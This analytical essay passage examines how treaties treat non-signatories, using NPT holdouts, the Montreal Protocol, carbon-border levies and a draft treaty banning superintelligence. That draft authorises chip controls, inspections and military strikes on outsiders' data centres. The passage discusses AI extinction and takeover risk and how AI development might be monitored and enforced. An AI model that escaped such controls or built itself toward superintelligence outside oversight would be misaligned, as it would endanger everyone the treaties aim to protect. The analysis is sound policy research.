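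Israel cannot buy power reactors from the main suppliers because it has stayed outside the treaty. In Resolution 487 of 1981, the UN Security Council also called on it to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. Israel refused, and the Council took no further action. Arab states have instead pressed for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement at the treaty's 2015 conference because of a proposal for talks on such a zone.

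### North Korea and the right to leave

The Vienna Convention allows a state to leave a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with every party's agreement. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, the UN secretary-general replied that it needed the consent of all the other parties. (Whether part of a state may leave the state is a different question, which Quebec raised.)

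Article X of the NPT allows a member to leave if the member itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. The notice period gives others time to change its mind.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspect sites. It suspended the withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days of the notice period in 1993. Other members disagreed about whether this was valid, and conference chairs have since avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a member.

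The UN Security Council made the dispute almost irrelevant after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. In Resolution 1718, it ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons, observe the duties of an NPT member and retract its withdrawal. The resolution imposed the treaty's duties on North Korea against its will, though the country had accepted the Council's power to do this by joining the UN in 1991. Later resolutions banned its coal exports and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea kept building weapons, and the Council could not make it stop despite having the legal authority to order it to.

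There is a good case for treating North Korea more harshly than a state that never signed. It gained technology and legitimacy as a member while hiding parts of its nuclear programme, and leaving a treaty does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. But if the Council can reimpose every duty on any state that leaves, the right to leave means little. A fairer rule would hold a departing state responsible for past breaches and require new evidence of danger before the Council imposes further duties.

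### Danger, alliance and legal status

| State | Relation to the NPT | Binding UN nuclear sanctions | Civil nuclear trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | None | Open since 2008 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | None | Mostly closed, except with China |
| Israel | Never joined | None | Mostly closed |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | Since 2006 | Closed |

Legal status explains why the UN Security Council has imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes on North Korea and Iran, which both joined the NPT, but not on India, Pakistan or Israel, which have nuclear weapons but never joined. Staying outside the treaty is not enough to provoke punishment. South Sudan did so for years after its independence in 2011, and no one objected, because it had no nuclear programme.

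The danger each state posed is a weaker explanation for how it was treated. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. India and Pakistan also fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests. Arsenal size is a crude measure of danger, and North Korea's threats and Pakistan's role in spreading nuclear technology were real reasons to suspect them. But neither reason explains why the treatment changed without a change in the weapons.

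Pakistan is the best example, because its alliance with the United States explains the timing of American aid and sanctions much better than its nuclear programme does. From 1985, American law made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents certified this while Pakistan was helping the Afghans fight the Soviet army, and stopped in 1990, the year after the Soviet withdrawal. In September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan again, it waived the sanctions it had imposed in 1998.

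The United States was not always lenient with its allies. In the 1970s, it made South Korea abandon a weapons programme by threatening the alliance. South Korea was easier to stop because it depended on American protection. States that already had a bomb were much harder to stop, and nobody has yet used force to take one's nuclear weapons away. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country could build a bomb. This record gives a government that fears attack a reason to finish its weapon quickly.

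An AI enforcer that nobody could escape would remove the advantage of finishing first. If it followed a fixed text, it might treat allies and enemies alike, which India and Iran could both see as an improvement. If people directed it, nothing in the record suggests they would refuse to make exceptions for their allies.

### India's charge of discrimination

India argued from the beginning that the treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons while letting five others keep theirs. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that tested a bomb before 1967, which seems rather like the hereditary nobility that Kant rejected.

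Defenders of the treaty usually answer that it recorded an existing division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and committed the nuclear powers to ending it. More than 180 states accepted non-nuclear status, including several that could have built bombs, because they would be safer if their neighbours accepted it too. An unequal rule that keeps the number of nuclear powers at nine may be better for everyone than an equal rule that lets it reach forty. Nobody forced India to sign, so it cannot complain that the treaty took anything from it.

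This answer justifies a temporary inequality far better than a permanent one. More than half a century later, all five nuclear powers still have their weapons, and the 1995 extension removed the date at which the others could have left. India's freedom not to sign is also only a partial reply, because the Suppliers Group and Resolution 1172 applied the treaty's classes to India anyway.

India's conduct weakens its complaint about the treaty but doesn't refute it. India has proposed global disarmament, most fully in Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 plan. But it later ruled out joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state and accepted a trade exception that Pakistan could not get. To that extent, India was a strategic holdout. The treaty's nuclear-armed members could have tested the rest of its objection by disarming, but they never did.

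### Iran in late 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and has no nuclear weapon, but Israel and the United States have bombed its nuclear sites in two wars. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

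In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) records Iran's reply that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran's president offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. China and Russia can veto new sanctions, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. By mid-November the IAEA was asking for urgent access to Isfahan, where it had seen regular traffic near tunnels that probably hold highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

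In September, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty, and one senior member called withdrawal a serious national demand in Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the parliament's national security committee, said that senior officials had decided against leaving. In his own view, Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, according to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). His reasoning fits the record of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea well. To withdraw, Iran could cite the attacks as extraordinary events under Article X, and its duty to admit inspectors would end once it left.

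The Security Council had not authorised the 2026 strikes, so their legality depends on whether they were self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) describes a letter to the Council in which the United States claimed to be defending itself and Israel in a continuing armed conflict. A later American statement, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, cites Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024.

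Brian Finucane, who once helped draft such letters, rejects this argument in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). The United States had announced a ceasefire in June 2025, so the attack in February began a new use of force. The ceasefire is particularly hard to reconcile with the American case. Further talks were also due the week after the attack. The United States had joined the Council in condemning Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor, on the grounds that the capacity to harm another state does not justify attacking it. Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* calls the strikes a war of aggression, but also condemns Iran's attacks on other states in the region.

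Under the same reading of the law, the signatories to the two-rule framework could not bomb the republic's data centres merely because it might build a superintelligence there. They would need evidence of an imminent attack or a Council decision. Waiting for either could be dangerous, but dropping the restriction would let any strong state attack a weaker one over what it might build.

The dispute also affects any agreement that ends the conflict. Al-Monitor's *Trump says interim accord with Iran to end war is "over"* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 and that President Trump declared it "over" in July after new American strikes. If the strikes were unlawful and Iran accepted a nuclear treaty because of them, Article 52 would make that treaty void, even if it allowed extensive inspections.

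## The Montreal Protocol: trade bans against countries that stayed out

A treaty cannot bind a state that stays outside it, but its members can restrict their trade with that state. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

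### What a country could gain by staying out

CFCs once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. They spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that kept using them would get the same protection from skin cancer as the countries that stopped. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for.

An outsider could also profit from the CFC ban itself. As members closed their CFC plants, a plant in a non-member country could take over their customers. If enough production moved there, the members would have borne the expense of closing their plants without reducing total pollution. Unlike Rhode Island under the Articles of Confederation, the outsider could not veto the agreement, and it gained when the others went ahead.

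### Article 4

The treaty deals with countries that stay out by banning some trade with them. The 1987 version of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4* gave members a year from the treaty's start to stop importing the controlled chemicals from any non-party. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-parties too. They could not introduce new subsidies for exporting equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals, though equipment for recycling or replacing them was exempt. Later amendments banned every member from exporting the chemicals to non-parties and extended the bans to newer chemicals.

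Members also promised to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Such a ban could have badly hurt electronics exporters, because factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents. In 1993 the members decided it was not feasible; a customs officer can't tell from a finished circuit board how the factory cleaned it.

The trade bans therefore cover only the chemicals and some products that contain them, so an outsider could still sell its wheat and steel.

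### The exemption for outsiders who comply

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets members trade normally with a non-party if they find, at one of their meetings, that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to prove it. In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia on these grounds before it joined. In 1993, UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had not yet ratified the treaty's 1990 amendment, on condition that they submit another year's data.

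Suppose two countries refuse to sign, and one closes its CFC plants while the other builds more. A penalty for conduct falls only on the second country, but a penalty for refusing to sign falls on both. The penalty for conduct is much easier to justify to someone who never agreed to the treaty, because it only requires arguing that CFCs harm other people, while the penalty for refusing also requires arguing that the first country owes the members its signature.

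Paragraph 8 mostly penalises conduct, but it also partly penalises staying out of the treaty. Full compliance includes Article 4, so an exempt outsider must join the boycott of other outsiders. The members judge whether it has complied, and it has no vote. The treaty gives extra time only to developing countries that are parties, so paragraph 8, read literally, held a poor outsider to the rich countries' timetable. In 1995 a poor member could lawfully import CFCs from another member, but a poor outsider that used the same amount could not, solely because it had not joined.

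Members that refuse later additions to the treaty can also face trade bans. Under paragraph 9 in UNEP's current text, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it joined the treaty decades ago. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind those who voted against them. The protocol began with eight chemicals and now controls nearly a hundred. Most people welcome that growth, but it shows how far a narrow framework can expand when countries lose trade by staying out of each extension.

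Most countries that used the exemption were slow to ratify, not opposed to the treaty, and no conscientious holdout has tested the exemption. The last decision in UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*, from 2012, concerns seven countries, including Kenya and Bolivia, that had not yet joined a 1999 amendment. Under the two-rule framework, a similar clause would let the island republic refuse to sign and still buy advanced chips if it let inspectors confirm it was not building a superintelligence, but the clause would not help a republic that objected to the inspectors.

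### Time and money for poor countries

Article 5 of the protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

China and India still stayed out at first. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and that poor countries could not afford the substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. The Fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992.

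Unlike Nozick's agency, the Fund pays only members, so a poor country that stayed out faced the trade ban with no compensation.

When East Timor ratified the protocol in September 2009, the protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties that every UN member had joined. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

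### Threats, money or cheap substitutes

Cheap substitutes best explain why the large producers acted at all. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country followed. A country that gains that much by acting alone has no reason to free-ride. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries had made by the end of the 1980s were about what self-interest would have produced without a treaty.

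This does not explain why the rest of the world joined. South Korea first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992, when its exporters risked losing their markets. The trade threat probably mattered less to China and India, whose factories could sell to huge home markets. Both joined soon after the Fund offered them money.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because something must still make the rich countries pay. In his view, the Fund turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions into the problem of getting them to pay for other countries' cuts. Every country that joined after 1990 faced the threat of trade bans, the offer of money and falling prices for substitutes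 at the same time, so nobody can measure their effects separately. The order in which countries joined suggests that the threat worked best on exporters and the money on large countries that could manage without foreign buyers.

### Why treaties without penalties stay small

No outside power can enforce an agreement between states, so in Barrett's theory a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of such treaties and finds that they achieve little when many countries share a resource.

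Suppose ten identical countries pollute the same air. Each unit of pollution cut is worth $1 to every country, no matter who cuts it. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 dollars, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country thinking only of itself cuts one unit, because the second would cost it $1.50 and bring it $1. If all ten do this, they cut 10 units in total and each gains a net $9.50.

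If all ten countries sign a treaty that takes everyone's benefit into account, each cuts 10 units and gains $50. If one leaves, the other nine still cut 9 units each, while the country that left cuts only one and gains $81.50. The remaining members have the same incentive to leave until only three are left. The ten countries then cut 16 units in total, compared with 10 without a treaty and 100 if all had cooperated.

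The deserting country would have stayed in the treaty if a trade ban had cost it more than $31.50. Barrett points out that when outsiders are penalized, joining a treaty is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because each country wants to join once enough others have. Losing nine markets matters to a country even if losing one may not matter much.

An AI enforcer would be the outside power that Barrett's model lacks, so trade penalties would matter most in the years before the enforcer existed. They would also have to work better than they did for ozone, because the ozone layer can recover even if a few countries cheat, but a single country that cheats might be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail.

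### People who refuse to leave anyone out

The theory predicts that the smallest group able to profit from cooperating will cooperate and let the others free-ride. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested a similar prediction on 164 people in Amsterdam. In each round, four players were given 20 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. In one version of the game, each player received 0.4 points for every point in the pool, and in another, 0.65.

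Before contributing, players could volunteer for a body whose members had to contribute all their points. The body formed only if every volunteer then voted for it, and its members shared a charge of 2 points. It had no power over anyone who stayed out. The same four people played together for 20 rounds. Of the participants, 76 played without the option of forming a body. In the theoretical model, the body punishes members who hold back points, whereas in the main experiment it took members' points directly. A further test with real punishments gave similar results.

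In the 0.4 version, a body of three would earn each member about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the player left outside would earn 44. Three self-interested volunteers should have accepted this, but the actual volunteers accepted it in only 15 of 65 cases. Across both versions, volunteers voted down 165 of the 223 bodies that would have left someone out. Some of those would have lost their members money, but volunteers also rejected 112 of the 164 profitable ones. When all four players volunteered, they approved the body in 169 of 213 cases.

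Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a sense of fairness, since members dislike contributing while someone else free-rides. The rejection rate somewhat overstates this dislike, because a single volunteer could block the body. A player might also have voted no to pressure the outsider into joining in the next round. Despite the many rejections, the option of forming a body raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the 0.4 version. The rise in the other version, from 12.4 to 14.1, could have been due to chance.

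A framework's own members may therefore refuse to tolerate holdouts, even when a framework that left holdouts alone would be better for everyone than no framework. But volunteers in the experiment had to vote before they knew whether the outsider would contribute. An exemption like the one in paragraph 8 would let members distinguish a free rider from an outsider that does its share.

### Nordhaus's climate club

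Countries have found it much harder to cooperate on climate change than on ozone, because replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The figures show its gain or loss in billions of dollars a year:

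| Tariff on non-members | If it stays out | If it joins | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on countries that stay out, joining would cost the United States $11.6 billion more in emission cuts and save it only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With the tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out, but gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining outsiders.

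Nordhaus then modelled the choices of 15 regions covering the world. None joined without a tariff. Nine joined with a 1 per cent tariff and a carbon price of $25, and 13 joined with a 6 per cent tariff and a carbon price of $50. At a carbon price of $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

Most of the change in the American example comes from the profit on taxing outsiders. This makes the threat believable, since members gain by carrying it out, but it also gives them a reason to be content for holdouts to stay out. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but a trade war could wipe out the gain. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

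The legitimacy problem is serious. The tariff would apply to all of an outsider's exports, including those that cause no emissions. In 12 per cent of Nordhaus's cases, a region ended up worse off than if no country had cooperated. This happened most often to South Africa and to the former Soviet countries he groups as Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce. They must either make expensive cuts or pay the tariff, so the club threatens them with harm as well as the loss of a benefit.

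### The EU's carbon border levy

Nordhaus chose a uniform tariff because he thought taxing only the carbon in imports would do little to bring countries into a climate club. Most emissions come from things that countries never export, such as American electricity. The European Union has nevertheless taxed the carbon in some imports since 1 January 2026. It charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions from making those goods, so that foreign goods bear the same carbon cost as European ones.

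The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the levy as a way to prevent production from moving to countries with weaker rules and to encourage lower emissions worldwide. On 1 December 2026 the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products from 2028, including machinery and household appliances. According to Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* (2026), the expansion would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

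The levy penalises conduct more precisely than Nordhaus's club would, because there is no treaty to sign and the charge depends on how a factory made the goods. But a factory needs verified data to show that its goods are clean. Without that data, the importer must use a default figure set by the EU. Chinese manufacturers object that these defaults differ between countries. China's commerce ministry is collecting firms' views until 31 December on whether the levy discriminates against them and breaks trade rules.

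Other governments object to the levy itself. India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the EU for imposing its own carbon price on them (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2025). In August 2026, environment ministers from the BRICS group, which includes both countries as well as China and Brazil, rejected such levies as trade barriers, according to Choubey's *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers* (2026). These countries signed the Paris Agreement of 2015, but it lets each country choose its own climate target and sets higher expectations for rich countries than for poor ones.

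The EU can reasonably reply that it taxes only what people sell in its own market, and that European producers pay the same price. It would want the levy even if no other country changed its policy, because without it European factories would lose business to dirtier competitors. By that test, the levy is closer to an ordinary border duty than to the Senate's threat against Rhode Island.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, money for new equipment, and half the seats on the committee that spent the money. The EU's carbon border levy, by contrast, took effect for rich and poor exporters on the same day. The EU keeps the revenue, and the countries that pay have no vote on the price.

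## A draft ban on superintelligence and its rules for countries that do not sign

A draft treaty against superintelligence would let members bomb data centres in countries that never signed it, whereas the Montreal Protocol only restricts trade with non-members. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the full text in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it, but they want a text available in case leaders become alarmed.

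### The limits and the two countries that set them

Engineers count the arithmetic steps used to train an AI in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article IV of the draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. Developers may keep using models they trained before the treaty, but may not retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP.

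DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover training runs of a kind that companies have already completed without disaster. The draft sets the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It describes its figures as guesses.

Article V requires members to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

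An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only founding members are the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. Either can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Council can also amend the treaty by itself. Other members may attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore their suggestions. If the island republic signed, it would have to obey whatever the United States and China later agreed. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, have a vote on tighter limits.

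### From chip sales to airstrikes

The draft rewards countries for joining by letting them keep their AI chips and go on using existing models under supervision. Security for members is another suggested incentive. Under Article I, only members may own chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-members must go without them "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

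Article V requires members to get the technical body's approval for every transfer of AI chips. Article VI bars them by default from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-member, and requires permission to sell it any other reasonably modern chip, including processors for phones and laptops. Article VII puts inspectors and cameras in members' data centres and may let the Council switch off chips remotely, so a country that joins to obtain chips gives up final control over them. Article VIII forbids members to fund, teach, publish or host banned research, which would cut off a non-member's scientists as well as its factories.

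An outsider could still rent computing power over the internet from a member's monitored data centre. The authors say that members could cut off both this and outsiders' access to AI models if the other restrictions proved too weak.

Article X encourages members to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI projects in other countries, including by spying. If they find one, they should normally try sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. In an emergency, a member may use force without first trying milder measures.

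A strike must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for changing a government. Other members promise not to treat a permitted strike as aggression. Article I also requires them to help with reasonable measures against an outsider's project, or at least not to obstruct those measures.

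Article XV of the treaty allows withdrawal for extraordinary events, as the nuclear treaty does, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and Article XII still applies to it afterwards. A country with its own AI industry would therefore leave with less than it had when it joined, which gives a cautious government a reason never to sign.

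### Why one outsider could endanger everyone

The authors think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods could well cause human extinction, no matter which country built it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty.

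Small projects would be hard to find. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Research makes the problem worse by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, which has been falling by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of little more than 10²² FLOP could achieve what 10²⁴ achieves today.

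These figures are a good reason to watch outsiders and control large supplies of chips, but they do not show that every outsider is dangerous. Most countries have neither the chips nor the researchers to build a superintelligence, and a training run that breaks the limit may still produce nothing more dangerous than DeepSeek-V3.

The draft also has a gap that has grown since August 2025, when it said that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. It warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough and governments would also have to control how people use AI. Models have since become far better at research. A treaty signed now might therefore need to require much closer monitoring of ordinary users, both in member countries and outside them.

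### How sure a government must be before it attacks

Article XII requires "credible evidence" that a country is developing superintelligence or is about to start. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because under Article II members are to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Suppose the republic trains a medical model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A member could ask the technical body for an exemption for the same model, but the republic could not, because Article I reserves supervised work of this kind for members. Proof that the republic had trained the model would therefore also count as proof that it was aiming at superintelligence.

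A rule based on FLOP is much easier to apply than one based on intentions. Breaking it is a sensible reason to inspect a data centre but a poor reason to bomb one, because FLOP is a very weak indicator of danger.

Suppose a foreign data centre has one chance in 1,000 of producing a superintelligence before anyone could stop it, and a superintelligence has one chance in ten of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 800,000 lives. Bombing the data centre would end the danger but has one chance in twenty of starting a war that kills ten million, an expected loss of 500,000. On these figures, bombing is the lesser risk. But no intelligence agency could reliably distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, and at one in 2,000 the expected loss from leaving the data centre alone falls to 400,000, which makes bombing the greater risk.

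The draft lets any single member make this judgement and act on it. The Executive Council reviews the strike only afterwards, and its decisions generally need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could probably block a finding against itself. A member accused of cheating gets five days to explain itself and can complain about misuse of Protective Actions. The republic has neither right, although the Council may ask it for information.

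At a minimum, a non-signatory should get a chance to open the site to inspectors before anyone attacks it, and somebody other than the attacker should assess the evidence. The authors would answer that there may be no time. That could be true of a system already close to superintelligence, but if a country is still building a data centre, there is time to wait several days for an inspection.

### What members owe a country they deny chips

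Members may owe the republic nothing for a ban on superintelligence that they also accept, but denying it AI chips is different because they keep using their own. Uppsala University (2026) warns that a mid-sized country that limits its use of AI to avoid depending on others could fall irreversibly behind and, at the extreme, lose its place in entire sectors of the economy. The republic would then be in a similar position to the epileptic in Nozick's example, who is forbidden to drive and should be compensated for the extra cost of taxis. Its equivalent of a taxi would be computing power rented from a monitored data centre. Members should guarantee that access and pay any extra cost, but the draft includes neither commitment.

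The paper suggests that the American government could take over private chips under its constitutional power to seize property, which requires it to pay the owners, but a foreign owner whose chips a member seized under Article XII would not be compensated.

Paying outsiders would weaken the reward for joining, which is a reason to be strict with strategic holdouts. But the draft also denies chips to a country that has no AI projects and merely objects to a council of two. Its treatment of Taiwan suggests a better rule. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has a disputed status, so the draft proposes that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections without signing. Members could offer every outsider the same arrangement, much as the Montreal Protocol exempts non-parties that comply.

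### Self-defence against a machine that does not exist yet

Article XII claims that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter may allow pre-emptive action against a superintelligence project. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike just before an attack lands. They usually rely on a test from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1841 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

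The draft stretches this test a long way. It is met when a country is about to begin work that members presume is aimed at superintelligence, even if neither an attack nor the completion of a superintelligence is imminent. The draft cites as precedents the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases show that powerful states do such things, but not that the law allows them.

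The best argument for the draft is that Webster's test assumes defence will still be possible later, and a finished superintelligence might make it impossible. This is a serious reason to act early when the evidence against a project is strong, but it cannot justify striking a project just because it exceeded a FLOP limit.

Members also cannot solve the problem by agreeing among themselves that a strike is not aggression, because their treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not signed it.

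The Security Council offers a lawful route. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five members with a veto, but it would still need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of the steps that should normally come before force, but does not require the Council's approval. Requiring that approval would give non-signatories some protection.

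### A slower race instead of a ban

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a looser deal. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work to make it safe and spread its power widely.

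*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* considers a complete pause but favors Plan A. It predicts that a complete pause would collapse within years or decades, perhaps leading to a worse race, and argues that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues also worry about secret projects, but conclude that members should track chips more closely and restrict research. If the summary is right, a permanent ban needs ever more surveillance of outsiders, while a temporary ban needs it only until members have learned to build a superintelligence safely.

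Under the plan, the United States and China make the agreement, which then extends to the rest of the world. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this amounts to well-informed force. Governments share what they know about training methods, then forbid whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. If clout depends on computing power, the United States and China would have a majority between them, and the republic's vote would count for almost nothing. The critic expects the reply that powerful states simply behave this way. That may be realistic, but it gives the republic no reason to regard the result as an agreement.

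Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's outside evaluators could tell governments what is happening inside an AI company, but could not supply legal authority, fair procedures for disputes, or the capacity to enforce a ruling. Countries outside the agreement would need those things most, because they have no seat at the negotiations.

Other critics think the plan is too open, since published research could help anyone build a superintelligence with fewer chips. Its authors have replied that restricting what researchers may say would damage public debate about the risks. This choice is better for outsiders than Article VIII, because they can still read the evidence for the rules they are supposed to obey, but it also makes the plan depend more on controlling chips.

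### Leaving because somebody else never joined

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such a treaty should end. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign but that a few weaker states with some ability to build advanced AI do not. His treaty lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members cannot agree on them, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

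A member could also withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose the period by imagining that an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice at once could resume its own work before falling behind. Under the twelve-month rule of Scher and colleagues, the outsider could finish eight months before the member was free to respond. If no capable outsiders remained, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

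Scher and colleagues would attack the outsider's data centre, while Finke would release the treaty's members from their promises. Finke's rule spares the outsider a war, but it lets one country restart the race for everyone, which the treaty was supposed to prevent. The rule also gives members a strong motive to pressure the outsider long before it builds anything, and Finke expects them to do so.

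### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

In all three of these proposals, humans enforce rules on AI. Governments send the inspectors, block the chips and order any attacks. Finke assumes that governments have little beyond reputation to hold one another to the deal. Of the four texts, only *Treaty-Following AI* has AI enforce the rules.

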